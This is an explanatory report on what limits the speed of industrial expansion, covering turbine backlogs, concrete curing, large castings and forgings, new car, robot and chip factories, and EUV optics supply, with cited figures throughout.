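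They hold back from expanding because the deposits protect them only for the years already sold. A factory that GE Vernova decided to build today might open around 2030, just as the present backlog runs out, and would depend on orders not yet placed. Customers with reservations can also cancel and lose only the fee. The growing need for overhauls makes some expansion safer, since the company could use spare capacity in the 2030s to make replacement parts. Strazik said in December 2025 that the company would need to invest further in its supply chain if demand stayed at its current level until the mid-2030s, but that this decision was at least 18 months away. In July he described supply and demand for heavy-duty turbines as balanced for the next five or six years.

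The shortage is also profitable for manufacturers. GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt in 2026 should be almost 50% higher than in 2025, according to ServerNews. Manufacturers would expand slowly whether they feared another collapse or wanted to keep prices high, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive is behind it.

A buyer with enough money could take over the risk by promising to pay for a foundry's entire output for ten years, whether or not it still wanted the blades, and making a similar promise to the turbine maker. The firms would then have little reason to refuse. They would still need time to build the foundry, train its workers and prove that its blades are safe, so the extra turbines would probably not arrive before 2029 or 2030.

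## Concrete and very large castings

A buyer at the front of every queue still has to wait for concrete to harden and for thick pieces of steel and glass to cool. A manufacturer can save some of that time by changing the process, for example by adding heat or using a different cement. A new design can sometimes remove the slow step, but engineers then need time to prove that the design is safe.

### Why concrete takes 28 days

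Concrete is sand and gravel held together by cement and water. It hardens through a chemical reaction called *hydration*, not by drying. The surfaces of the cement grains dissolve, and the dissolved material combines with water to form new solids that grow into the gaps and bind everything together. Hydration slows after the first few days because the new solids coat the grains, and water has to diffuse through the coating to reach unreacted cement. Hydration stops wherever the concrete dries out, so crews keep the surface wet or cover it. STRUCTURE magazine (2014) recommends doing this for three to seven days on most jobs.

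According to The Constructor's *Why do we test concrete compressive strength after 28 days?*, concrete has gained 16% of its strength after one day, 40% after three, 65% after seven, 90% after 14 and 99% after 28. The source is weak, but a builder's blog post, *Some concrete specification requires the testing of compressive strength* (2015), gives a similar 64–70% for day seven. The actual percentages vary with the cement and the weather.

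Engineers usually specify concrete strength at 28 days. One reason is that fast- and slow-hardening cements have reached almost the same strength by then, according to Shen (2020) in *Time-dependent behaviour of structures (3)*. A test after four full weeks also falls on the same weekday as the pour. The date is a convention, and the American Concrete Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the construction documents can set another. According to the International Code Council, designers use 56 or 90 days for very strong concrete in the lower columns of tall buildings because a cheaper mix can then pass. The National Precast Concrete Association complains of a "28-day myth" and says that regulators who treat younger concrete as unfinished cause needless delays.

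Builders load concrete well before 28 days. After a day it can bear a person's weight, and crews can sometimes remove the moulds, according to Practical Engineering (2025). If crews waited 28 days before building on each floor, the frame of a 40-storey tower would take three years. In practice they often pour a floor a week, and in New York sometimes one every two or three days, using props to spread the new floor's weight over several older ones.

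To do this safely, they need to know how strong the concrete is. They can crush samples, or put temperature sensors in the concrete and calculate its *maturity*, which is the number of hours multiplied by the degrees above −10°C. Three days at 20°C give 2,160 degree-hours. The same concrete takes six days to reach that maturity at 5°C and two days at 35°C. The Louisiana Transportation Research Center found that accepting concrete on early maturity readings would save time and money, and that the method is becoming standard in the state. Slater (1926), in *Relation of 7-Day to 28-Day Compressive Strength of Mortar and Concrete*, was already arguing against the belief that strength at 7 days has little to do with strength at 28 days.

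### Faster hardening

The simplest way to save time is to order stronger concrete than the structure needs. If a slab must reach 30 megapascals (MPa, a unit of pressure) in seven days instead of 28 days, the builder can use a 46 MPa mix, because concrete reaches about 65% of its 28-day strength in seven days. Reaching 30 MPa in three days would require a 75 MPa mix, which costs far more and gives off more heat.

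Factories that make precast concrete, which hardens before it goes to the site, often use steam to speed up hardening. A typical cycle consists of three or four hours at normal temperature, two hours of warming to 60°C, six to twelve hours at that temperature, and slow cooling. The cycle takes less than a day, so the factory can use each mould daily. Hydration, the reaction that hardens concrete, has an energy barrier of roughly 40 kilojoules per mole, which makes it about seven times as fast at 60°C as at 20°C. Twelve hours at 60°C therefore advance hydration about as far as three and a half days at 20°C.

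Steam-cured concrete has coarser pores and may end up 5–15% weaker than the same mix hardened slowly. If it warms or cools too quickly, it cracks. If it gets hotter than about 70°C during curing, a mineral that normally forms in the first hours may instead form months or years later, when the concrete is hard, and its growth can split the concrete from inside.

Rapid-hardening cements gain strength quickly without heat. Calcium sulfoaluminate cement can reach 20 to 30 MPa in three or four hours, so crews use it to repair runways overnight. It costs perhaps two to four times as much as ordinary cement, and crews may have only 20 minutes to place it. Fast cements also tend to gain less strength later. The Concrete Centre (2021), a British industry body, cites research suggesting that concrete should gain about 18% in strength after the test date to offset the weakening effect of permanent loads.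 One concrete made with a rapid cement gained only 15% in the year after day 28.

High-alumina cement, an older fast cement, shows why engineers are cautious. It reaches most of its strength within a day, and British factories used it for roof beams after the Second World War. Its crystals slowly change into a denser form and leave pores behind, a problem that a strength test after one day or 28 days could not have revealed. In 1973 and 1974, roofs with such beams collapsed at two London schools, partly because of this change, and British engineers largely stopped using the cement in structures.

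A change of design can take hardening out of the construction schedule. Precast floor slabs in a factory's stock have already hardened when the customer orders them, and a crane can place them in minutes. This works best for standard pieces that fit on a truck. For a one-off building, precast parts might cost 10–20% more than concrete poured on site. A steel frame can carry load as soon as workers have tightened the bolts, but it needs fire protection and its own structural calculations. Switching to steel is easy at the start of a project, but once the authorities have approved a concrete frame, new drawings and permits may take more weeks than the steel saves.

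### How long a thick piece takes to cool

Hydration gives off heat, which is a problem in thick concrete for the same reason that large castings cool slowly. In a slab of thickness L that cools through both faces, heat has to travel at most L/2, so the rule of thickness squared over diffusivity gives

cooling time ≈ L² ÷ 4α

where α is the diffusivity. The exact solution shows that after this time the middle has lost about 89% of its excess temperature, provided the faces were cold from the start. For a metre of hot steel, with a diffusivity of 7 square millimetres per second, the time is 1 ÷ (4 × 0.000007) ≈ 36,000 seconds, or ten hours.

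| Material | Diffusivity | 10 cm thick | 1 m thick | 3 m thick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot steel | 7 mm²/s | 6 minutes | 10 hours | 4 days |
| Concrete | 1 mm²/s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 26 days |
| Borosilicate glass | 0.6 mm²/s | 70 minutes | 5 days | 43 days |

In still air, or in a sand mould that holds the heat in, cooling takes much longer.

A cubic metre of concrete with 350 kilograms of cement gives off about 105 megajoules in its first week, enough to warm it by 44°C. A thin slab loses this heat almost as fast as it forms, but the middle of a three-metre foundation keeps most of it. If the concrete goes in at 25°C, the middle approaches 70°C, where the risk of late swelling begins. The outside can also crack as it cools and shrinks around the hot core, so many specifications limit the temperature difference between the two to about 20°C.

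In thick pours, builders therefore try to slow the heating. They replace part of the cement with fly ash or slag, which react more slowly, use ice in place of some of the water, or insulate the surface to keep it warm. These measures lengthen the wait, and some of the mixes need 56 or 90 days to reach their specified strength.

The base of the Hoover Dam is about 200 metres thick and by the formula would take some 300 years to cool. The dam is much thinner towards the top, and its engineers estimated 125 years for the whole. They built it in separate blocks and pumped cold water through steel pipes set in the concrete about a metre and a half apart. Heat then had to travel less than a metre instead of up to a hundred, and the dam had cooled by the time the builders finished it, about two years after the first pour.

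### A telescope mirror

The Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile will have seven glass mirrors, each 8.4 metres across. The University of Arizona casts them in a rotating furnace, which *Sixth Mirror Casting Brings Giant Magellan Telescope Closer to Completion* (Stolte, 2021) describes as the only one of its kind. Nearly 20 tons of glass melt at up to 1,165°C and flow into a honeycomb mould, while the spinning curves the surface.

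The glass then cools very slowly for just over a month and takes another month and a half to reach room temperature, according to Tech Briefs' *Sixth Mirror Casting Brings Giant Magellan Telescope Closer to Completion*. For the seventh mirror, the University of Arizona's *The last required piece of the world's largest telescope takes shape* puts the total cooling time at three months, and *Giant Magellan Telescope project casts 7th and final mirror* puts it at four.

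Cold air or water would crack the glass. Even small temperature differences while it stiffens leave harmful permanent stresses. In a slab of thickness L and thermal diffusivity α that cools at a steady rate R, the middle stays hotter than the faces by RL²/8α. If this difference must not exceed one degree, a solid glass slab 70 centimetres thick can cool by only 0.85 degrees a day, and would take nearly four months to cool through the hundred degrees or so over which the glass stiffens.

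The real mirror is as deep as the solid slab at its edge, but it is mostly hollow. Its front plate is only 28 millimetres thick and on its own could cool 625 times as fast as the slab. The whole mirror takes far longer because ceramic blocks from the mould fill the hollow cells until it is cold, and all 8.4 metres have to stay at nearly the same temperature. The honeycomb still passes through the critical range in about a month, compared with four months for the slab.

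Faster cooling would hardly speed up the telescope. Each mirror takes five to six years to make, mostly for grinding and polishing, so the lab works on several at once, according to This Is Tucson. Cooling takes three months, about 5% of the total. The lab cast the first mirror in 2005 and the seventh in 2023, but cooling all seven took less than two years of furnace time.

The designers of the Extremely Large Telescope, also in Chile, avoided giant castings. Its 39-metre main mirror consists of 798 hexagons, each about 1.4 metres across and 5 centimetres thick, which manufacturers can cast and polish in parallel. But sensors and motors have to keep these hundreds of pieces aligned to within a tiny fraction of the width of a hair. The designers could rely on a segmented mirror because the Keck telescope in Hawaii had worked with 36 segments since the early 1990s.

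### Forging a ring for a reactor

The pressure vessel of a nuclear reactor is a steel container for the fuel and the hot water around it. Manufacturers weld it together from thick rings and domes. Each of these starts as an *ingot*, a cast block of steel, which a press shapes while it is hot. Large turbine rotors start the same way.

The ingot must be much heavier than the finished part because the forge cuts away the impure ends and machines off a lot of metal. Japan Steel Works, the best-known maker, told the nuclear company General Atomics that a product typically weighs 30% of its ingot or less, according to Mizia (2008), in *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Reactor Pressure Vessel Acquisition Strategy*. *Manufacturing of Large and Integral-Type Steel Forgings for Nuclear Steam Supply System* (1986) describes a 238-ton flange made from a 570-ton ingot, which is about 42%.

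The times below are rough estimates for one large ring that never waits for a machine, and any of them could be off by half.

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Melting and vacuum treatment | 1 day |
| Freezing of the ingot | 3–5 days |
| Heating and pressing, several rounds | 2–4 weeks |
| Slow cooling and hydrogen removal | 1–4 weeks |
| Rough machining and ultrasonic checks | 3–6 weeks |
| Hardening, quenching and tempering | 1–2 weeks |
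| Strength tests on samples | 2–4 weeks |
| Final machining | 4–8 weeks |

The total is three to seven months, of which freezing and various heat treatments take four to eleven weeks. The freezing time is the best documented. *Calculation of the Total Solidification Time for the 230t Large Steel Ingot* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2013) gives 40 hours by one method and 46 by another, and the steelworks removed the mould after 45.8 hours. For ingots of the same shape, the time rises with the square of the width, so a 600-tonne ingot would need about 87 hours.

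Pressing is slow because the press can work only while the steel is hot and soft. After perhaps an hour, the surface is too cold, and the piece goes back into the furnace for a day or more until the heat has reached the middle. The time in the furnace also lets unevenly mixed elements spread out, which takes a long time in some alloys. A 12-ton nickel alloy ingot needed more than 96 hours at about 1,200°C, according to *Microstructure and Homogenization Process of Large Ingot*.

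For the final heat treatment, workers heat the ring to around 900°C, cool it quickly in water and warm it again to about 650°C. A common rule is to hold the steel at temperature for an hour per 25 millimetres of thickness, which means 12 hours for a 300-millimetre wall. The quick cooling makes the steel strong, so the middle of a very thick piece, which cools more slowly, ends up weaker.

### Getting the hydrogen out

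Liquid steel picks up hydrogen from moisture. As the steel cools, it can hold less hydrogen, and the gas that collects inside can open small cracks called *flakes*. *Hydrogen Control of Large Bottom-Poured Forging Ingots at Ellwood Quality Steels* (Gabrielsson, Connolly and colleagues, 2020) calculates that even one part per million can build up enough pressure to crack the steel at room temperature if the hydrogen has nowhere harmless to collect.

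One remedy is to keep the solid forging at about 650°C until enough hydrogen has diffused out. Mirzaev, Vorob’ev and colleagues (2006), in *On the problem of hydrogen removal during heat treatment of large forgings*, calculated this diffusion with the equation for heating a cylinder, so the thickness rule applies here too. But hydrogen moves through steel hundreds of times more slowly than heat. At a diffusivity of 0.015 square millimetres per second, a plausible value for this temperature, half the hydrogen leaves a 300-millimetre wall in three to four days and 90% in two weeks. Shima, Yamada and Nakanishi of Kobe Steel describe rings for oil-processing reactors with walls at least that thick during heat treatment. In a solid rotor 1.8 metres across, removing half the hydrogen takes five weeks and 90% takes seven months.

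Steelmakers avoid most of this wait by removing the hydrogen while the steel is still liquid and they can stir it. At Ellwood, a steelmaker in Pennsylvania, each batch spends 10 to 30 minutes under vacuum. Argon bubbles alone left an average of 1.05 parts per million of hydrogen, and adding magnetic stirring lowered this to 0.59. Workers then have to keep moisture away during pouring, because the steel can absorb hydrogen again.

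Poor hydrogen control can cause trouble decades later. In 2012 inspectors found thousands of flakes in the vessels of two Belgian reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, which had run for about 30 years. The operator, Engie Electrabel, admits in *Hydrogen inclusions* that the forging had not removed all the hydrogen. A critical paper published by NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, claims that the vessel maker had done no hydrogen-removal treatment at all. Electrabel (2013) found the most flakes in the parts it had ranked most at risk because of their ingot size and hydrogen and sulphur content. Its tests showed that the steel between the flakes was almost as tough as sound steel, and the regulator eventually let both reactors restart. But they were idle for most of the time between mid-2012 and late 2015, far longer than any hydrogen treatment would have taken.

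### Few presses, long builds

The largest reactors need presses of about 14,000 to 15,000 tonnes and ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes, according to World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*. Only six companies on the association's list clearly have both: three in China and one each in Japan, South Korea and Russia. A buyer who can't use Chinese or Russian suppliers is left with two of the six. One such press commonly makes about four vessels a year alongside other work. Bain & Company's *A Clear Path for the New Nuclear Supply Chain* estimates that current capacity for large vessels is enough for zero to two American reactors a year.

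In 2008, the wait for ingot capacity was longer than the time needed to make a large vessel. Mizia reports that Japan Steel Works wanted customers to reserve capacity five to six years ahead, and that making the vessel then took another three to four years. In 2026, an executive of the start-up Fermi America put the lead time for large vessels and steam generators at 42 to 54 months, according to S&P Global. If a vessel still takes three to four years to make, most of today's lead time is work and waiting inside the factories, and moving to the front of the queue would save a year and a half at most.

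Part of the old queue disappeared because capacity grew and demand fell. Japan Steel Works had tripled its capacity to 12 sets of reactor parts a year by early 2011. After the Fukushima accident that March, the company expected orders to fill only 70% of the enlarged plant. Building a press is comparatively quick. The German company Saarschmiede built a 12,000-tonne press in two years, according to World Nuclear News' *New press for nuclear market*. The press takes ingots of up to 370 tonnes, enough for all but the largest vessels.

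### Welding instead of waiting

Forging one ring takes three to seven months, and a factory can work on several at once, so much of the three to four years must go into joining and finishing the vessel. According to *Advancing Nuclear Component Manufacturing* (Talamantes-Silva, 2023), welders fill a joint 200 millimetres deep in 70 to 90 passes, which takes weeks or months with the usual methods. Between stages they stop to inspect and heat-treat the weld.

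Sheffield Forgemasters, the British company where Talamantes-Silva is research director, has developed a faster welding process in which an electron beam in a vacuum melts the joint through its full depth in a single pass. Sheffield Forgemasters (2022) reported joining two rings three metres across and 200 millimetres thick in 140 minutes. The company later completed all four thick welds of a full-size demonstration vessel for a small reactor in less than 24 hours, which it compares with about a year for the usual method, according to World Nuclear News' *British company pioneers new nuclear welding technique*. These comparisons are the company's own and leave out the time for setting up the vacuum equipment, but even a saving of several months would be large.

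Reactor makers prefer large one-piece forgings because plant operators have to check every weld for as long as the reactor runs. If welds become quick and reliable, designers can use more and smaller pieces, which solidify and lose their hydrogen sooner and fit presses that can't handle a 600-tonne ingot. Sheffield's press has a capacity of 10,000 tonnes and takes ingots of up to 285 tonnes.

Getting electron-beam welding approved takes longer than the welding itself. Sheffield began work on the process in 2015, and by October 2023 no reactor was using it. Talamantes-Silva names acceptance under codes and standards as a remaining challenge. Changing the material also requires a long approval. Mizia's report estimates that approval under the American code for hot reactor parts takes about a year for steels already in use elsewhere, and two to three years for a new alloy. If electron-beam welding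 needs another three years of tests and paperwork and saves one year per vessel, buyers should start with the old method whether they want one vessel or dozens, but those planning to order dozens should also pay for the approval in the meantime.

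## New factories for cars, robots and chips

A buyer who wants more than the existing factories can make has to wait for new capacity. Tesla delivered its first Shanghai-made cars about a year and a half after agreeing to build a plant there. TSMC took about four and a half years from announcing its first factory in Arizona to making chips in volume. Chip factories are harder to build than car factories, but permits, working hours and a shortage of trained people also explain part of the difference.

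### From the decision to the first sale

To build a factory, a company has to find a site, design the plant and get permits. It then puts up the building, installs the machines and makes trial products until they come out right every time, which engineers call *qualifying* the process. Staff have to learn the work before the plant can sell anything, and output and yield keep rising for months after the first sale. The durations below are rough estimates.

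| Stage | Car or robot plant in China | Advanced chip factory in the US | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | 3–6 months | 12–18 months | at once |
| Building | 5–8 months | 15–24 months | when the main permits arrive |
| Delivery of machines | 4–12 months | 12–24 months | once the company knows what it will make |
| Installing machines | 2–4 months | 6–12 months | when part of the building is ready |
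| Qualifying the process | 1–3 months | 6–12 months | when one complete line works |
| Training staff | 2–6 months | 6–18 months | at once, in another plant |
| Reaching full output | 6–12 months | a year or more | after the first sale |

Permits, building, installation and qualification have to follow one another. Together they take 11 to 21 months for the Chinese plant and 39 to 66 months for the American chip factory. Real projects save some of this time because crews can install machines at one end of a building while others finish the far end.

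Machine deliveries don't add to the total lead time if the company orders early enough. A chipmaker that orders on the first day has its machines within two years, before the building is ready for them. But it risks paying deposits on machines and then failing to get its permits. Training can also overlap with construction. TSMC sent about 600 American engineers to Taiwan to learn in its existing factories while crews were still building in Arizona.

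### Tesla in Shanghai

Reports of Tesla's speed in Shanghai give different figures because they measure different periods.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Electricity connection | 168 working days |
| Groundbreaking, January 2019 | Trial cars | 8 to 9½ months |
| Groundbreaking | First deliveries to customers | 357 days |
| Agreement with the city, July 2018 | First deliveries to customers | more than 17 months |

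The 168 working days come from the state news agency Xinhua. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) converts them to about six months, which is right only if people worked six days a week. With a five-day week, it would be nearly eight months. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) confirms that the count ends with the final electrical work, so it doesn't include making a car.

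Tesla announced on 23 October 2019 that it was making complete cars on a trial basis, nine and a half months after groundbreaking. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, puts this period at eight months, which would mean the trials began in September. The first deliveries came 357 days after groundbreaking, according to Wccftech's *Tesla has Commenced Model 3 Deliveries From its Shanghai Gigafactory*.

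The last row is closest to the expansion time a buyer would experience. Tesla signed its agreement with the Shanghai government in July 2018 and broke ground on 7 January 2019, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). In the six months between, the company had to buy the land, arrange loans and get its permits. The public consultation on the environmental impact lasted ten working days, according to iiab.live's *Gigafactory Shanghai*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Shanghai "Gigafactory" Revealed* reports that crews were already preparing the site in December.

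Other companies in the area had needed at least 17 months for comparable buildings, according to InsideEVs. Ivan Su, a Morningstar analyst, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the speed of the approvals surprised him. He took it, along with quick loans from state-owned banks, as a sign of strong support from Beijing. Tesla was also already building the same car in California, so it knew which machines it needed and what could go wrong with them.

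The plant was far from full output when it opened. Musk's target for the end of 2019 was 1,000 cars a week. That is about 50,000 a year, a fifth of the 250,000 planned for the first phase.

Tesla later nearly matched this pace. Its battery factory in the same district made its first product nine months after construction began, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build if money were no object, compared with the usual 10 to 12, and two years or more in most Western countries. Their estimate includes construction and setting up the production line, but not the months of preparation that Tesla needed before groundbreaking.

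### Refitting a car plant

Western companies can avoid much of the wait by refitting one of their existing factories, where the building, power supply and most of the workforce are already in place. Denain and Rivière give 6 to 10 months for refitting an American car plant. They give 8 to 10 months for Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which has three million square feet (280,000 square metres) of floor space and is changing from petrol to electric vehicles. Refitting saves less time in China, where a new plant takes about as long as a refit.

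These months cover only the shutdown itself. Ford announced the Louisville project in August 2025 and aimed to sell the first electric pickups from it in 2027, at least 16 months later. A factory that makes 250,000 cars a year would also lose about 170,000 to 210,000 cars of output during a shutdown of 8 to 10 months. A company that wants more robots and is willing to make fewer cars can accept that loss, but one that wants more of both has to build a new factory.

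### How many robots the parts would allow

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière, and output had been doubling every six months. The Shanghai company AgiBot alone expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), though they may not all be humanoids. Many buyers so far have wanted robots for research or publicity. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts think manufacturers can already build more humanoids than customers want.

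Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become so useful that demand for them is practically unlimited. They divide the world's yearly production of each part by the number needed for one robot.

| Part | Humanoids a year if robots got the whole world supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
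| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,500,000 |

A *reducer* is a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The world makes about three million precision planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Each also needs four cycloidal reducers, and the world makes about two million of those. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the supply.

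The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the output of 2025. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the limit in two and a half years, though Denain and Rivière expect growth to slow. Shortages would appear earlier, because other industries need reducers too. Factories install about 570,000 industrial robot arms a year, and these probably take most of the cycloidal reducers. More skilful hands would also lower the limit. Denain and Rivière calculate that a robot with as many hand motors as Tesla's Optimus could need three times as many reducers or more, although those for fingers are much smaller. Warehouse work may not require such hands.

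### Making a reducer

In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft rolls a disc with rounded lobes around the inside of a ring of pins. In a strain wave reducer, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid ring. If the cup has 100 teeth and the ring 102, each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, so the motor turns 50 times for every turn of the joint.

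To make a reducer, manufacturers shape steel blanks on lathes, cut the teeth and harden the parts in a furnace. The heat distorts the steel slightly, so machines then grind the important surfaces to within a few micrometres. Workers measure the parts, match those that fit together best, add bearings and grease, and run the finished reducer under load. The flexible cup is the most difficult part to make well. It bends twice with every turn of the motor and cracks early if the steel contains impurities.

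Making reducers does not require a clean room, and the tolerances are about a thousand times coarser than those in a chip factory. A reducer maker can expand by one grinding machine at a time in an ordinary industrial building, and companies that make gears for cars already have many of the necessary skills. A chipmaker has to buy hundreds of different machines, some with only one supplier, before it can sell anything. Engineers can identify a bad gear by measuring it within days, while a flaw in a wafer may stay hidden for months. Testing a reducer for wear takes longer, because cycloidal reducers often have a rated life of 6,000 hours, more than eight months of continuous running.

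Chinese robot makers still rely on Western and Japanese firms for high-end components, according to MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China. Denain and Rivière expect Chinese suppliers to catch up by investing heavily and accepting low margins, as Chinese firms did with solar panels and batteries. Under present plans, output of reducers would reach at least twice its current level by 2028 and four times by 2030. Denain and Rivière consider an increase of 10 to 30 times plausible if demand jumped, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

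Robot makers would also need assembly plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 million square metres) of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, most of whom could train during construction. The floor area is uncertain because it is based on the plans for a single factory, RoboFab. Its American owner, Agility, plans to make 10,000 robots a year there but makes only 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière assume 6,000, which seems plausible because car factories make about as many vehicles per square foot, and cars are bigger than humanoids.

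If demand jumped at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding parts production. Denain and Rivière think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A separate estimate, based partly on wartime growth rates, is 10 to 30 million.

All these figures assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build more robots, and don't model a very capable AI running the project. They expect robot labour to speed up growth only after the first few waves of production, because it takes many robots to do much of the building.

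### Chip factories by country

The fullest data on chip factories come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a Georgetown University study of about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The times run from the start of construction to the start of production and leave out earlier planning and permits.

| Region | Average time | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 days | 20 |
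| Taiwan | 654 days | 22 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days | 23 |
| China | 701 days | 23 |
| Americas | 736 days | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days | 26 |
| World | 682 days | 22 |

The differences grew over time. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan averaged 642 days and China 675.

VerWey blames American permit rules for part of this. Reviews for a large fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, but most of that time comes before construction, so it isn't in the 918 days. Some permits, such as those for special chemicals and gases, can cause delays later. Companies also stop projects for business reasons. Intel began building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left the finished building empty when demand fell short, and started production there in 2020. The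 US average for the 2010s covers only 22 fabs, so if Fab 42 is one of them, it alone raises the average by more than 100 days.

A fab's size has little effect on how long it takes to build. China's largest fabs, which can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 days to build on average, less than Chinese fabs in general. With enough workers, a builder can put up all parts of a large building at the same time. Taiwan's largest fabs took longer than its average, at 731 days, but there were only four of them.

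Exyte, a company that designs and builds chip factories, says that building one takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. It attributes the difference to slow permitting in the United States and to American crews not working around the clock.

### From an empty building to volume output

The dates below come from the companies' announcements. The first three plants belong to TSMC or a joint venture that it controls.

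| Plant | Construction began | First machines | Volume production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (Fab 18) | January 2018 | early 2019 | spring 2020 | 27 months |
| Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | late 2023 | December 2024 | 32 months |
| Phoenix, Arizona (first fab) | April 2021 | December 2022 | late 2024 | about 43 months |
| Rapidus, Chitose, Japan | September 2023 | December 2024 | planned for 2027 | at least 40 months |

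At Tainan and Kumamoto, about a year or slightly more passed between the first machines and volume production. In Arizona it took about two years, longer than the construction before it. TSMC said it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install such machines. The chips themselves were not the main problem, because TSMC already ran the process in Taiwan. Rapidus is also allowing at least two years, but it has to learn a process it has never run in volume.

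Installation is slow because a fab has hundreds of machines, and each needs its own connections for power, pure water, gases and exhaust. Workers then check that every machine works correctly before engineers send wafers through the whole line. A new fab has few wafers in it, so the first ones hardly wait, and three rounds of trial and correction at 40 days each take four months instead of the year they would take in a busy fab. A 1,000-hour endurance test of the finished chips adds six weeks. The remaining machines often arrive in stages over the following years, so volume production can begin long before the fab is fully equipped.

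Planned dates tend to be optimistic. The industry association SEMI expected 18 new fabs to start construction in 2025 and most of them to be operating by 2026 or 2027, according to Semiconductor Digest. TrendForce found that TSMC in Arizona, Intel in Ohio and Samsung in Texas had all fallen behind their original targets. Intel first postponed its Ohio plant from 2025 to the end of 2026, then in 2025 postponed it again to 2030 or 2031. Intel was short of customers and cash at the time, so that delay is weak evidence of how fast a builder can work.

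### The lithography machines

A new fab for the most advanced chips can't open without ASML's EUV machines, and its output determines roughly how many it needs. A fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV exposures on each, needs 500,000 exposures a month. In *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, a 2020 World of Photonics interview, Peter Kürz of Zeiss said the machines process more than 170 wafers an hour. Running at that speed 70% of the time, one machine makes about 86,000 exposures a month, so the fab needs six. The figure of 20 exposures per wafer is a guess, and newer machines are faster.

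ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) forecast about 65 standard machines for 2026, enough to equip about eleven such fabs. The company is looking for ways to exceed the 110 planned for 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

Capacity will grow faster than the number of machines. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen said that the machines for 2027 are newer models, so 30% more machines will process about 45% more wafers. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use. Many are mainly software, so chipmakers get more output immediately, with little downtime.

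ASML is getting some of the space for the extra machines by switching clean-room cabins from research to production, according to TNW. Cutting the build time to 15 or 16 weeks frees more space.

The wait until 2028 for a newly ordered machine may not delay a chipmaker that still has to build its fab, since construction takes just as long. But a chipmaker with an empty clean room ready loses a month of production for each month it waits.

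### Mirrors that take months

ASML's annual report states that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of machines ASML can make, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Only two sites in the world, Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany, can build the optics.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with mirrors. If one of these mirrors were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high. Zeiss says a mirror takes months to make. Kürz said in 2020 that the newest type, used in High-NA machines, took more than a year, but Zeiss was then making the first ones, and the time may have fallen since.

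Workers grind the blank to shape, and robots polish it. A measuring machine then maps the remaining errors, and a beam of ions removes material from the high spots, a few atoms at a time. Slides by Bihr (2022) of Zeiss show that a mirror goes through repeated rounds of polishing and measuring. Each round corrects the errors found in the last, so the rounds can't run in parallel. If a round takes three weeks and a mirror needs ten rounds, polishing takes 30 weeks, however many polishing robots Zeiss owns. Finally, the mirror gets a reflective coating of more than 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick.

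More equipment lets Zeiss work on more mirrors at once. A standard EUV machine has six mirrors in its projection optics alone, so the 85 machines planned for 2027 need 510. If each mirror takes nine months, Zeiss has about 380 in production at any time. For 110 machines it would need about 500 in production, which would require more polishing robots, measuring machines and floor space. The measuring machines are large projects themselves, and those for High-NA mirrors weigh 150 tons and stand in vacuum chambers, according to Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*.

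Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres for production and related work in Oberkochen. Zeiss (2026) announced in July that staff were moving into the first new building, an office block, about four years after the groundbreaking. The other buildings will follow in stages. Zeiss employs more than 2,700 people in Oberkochen to make optics for chip production and has sought about 1,000 more in a single year. Many of its specialists learned to polish by hand as apprentices before moving on to machines.

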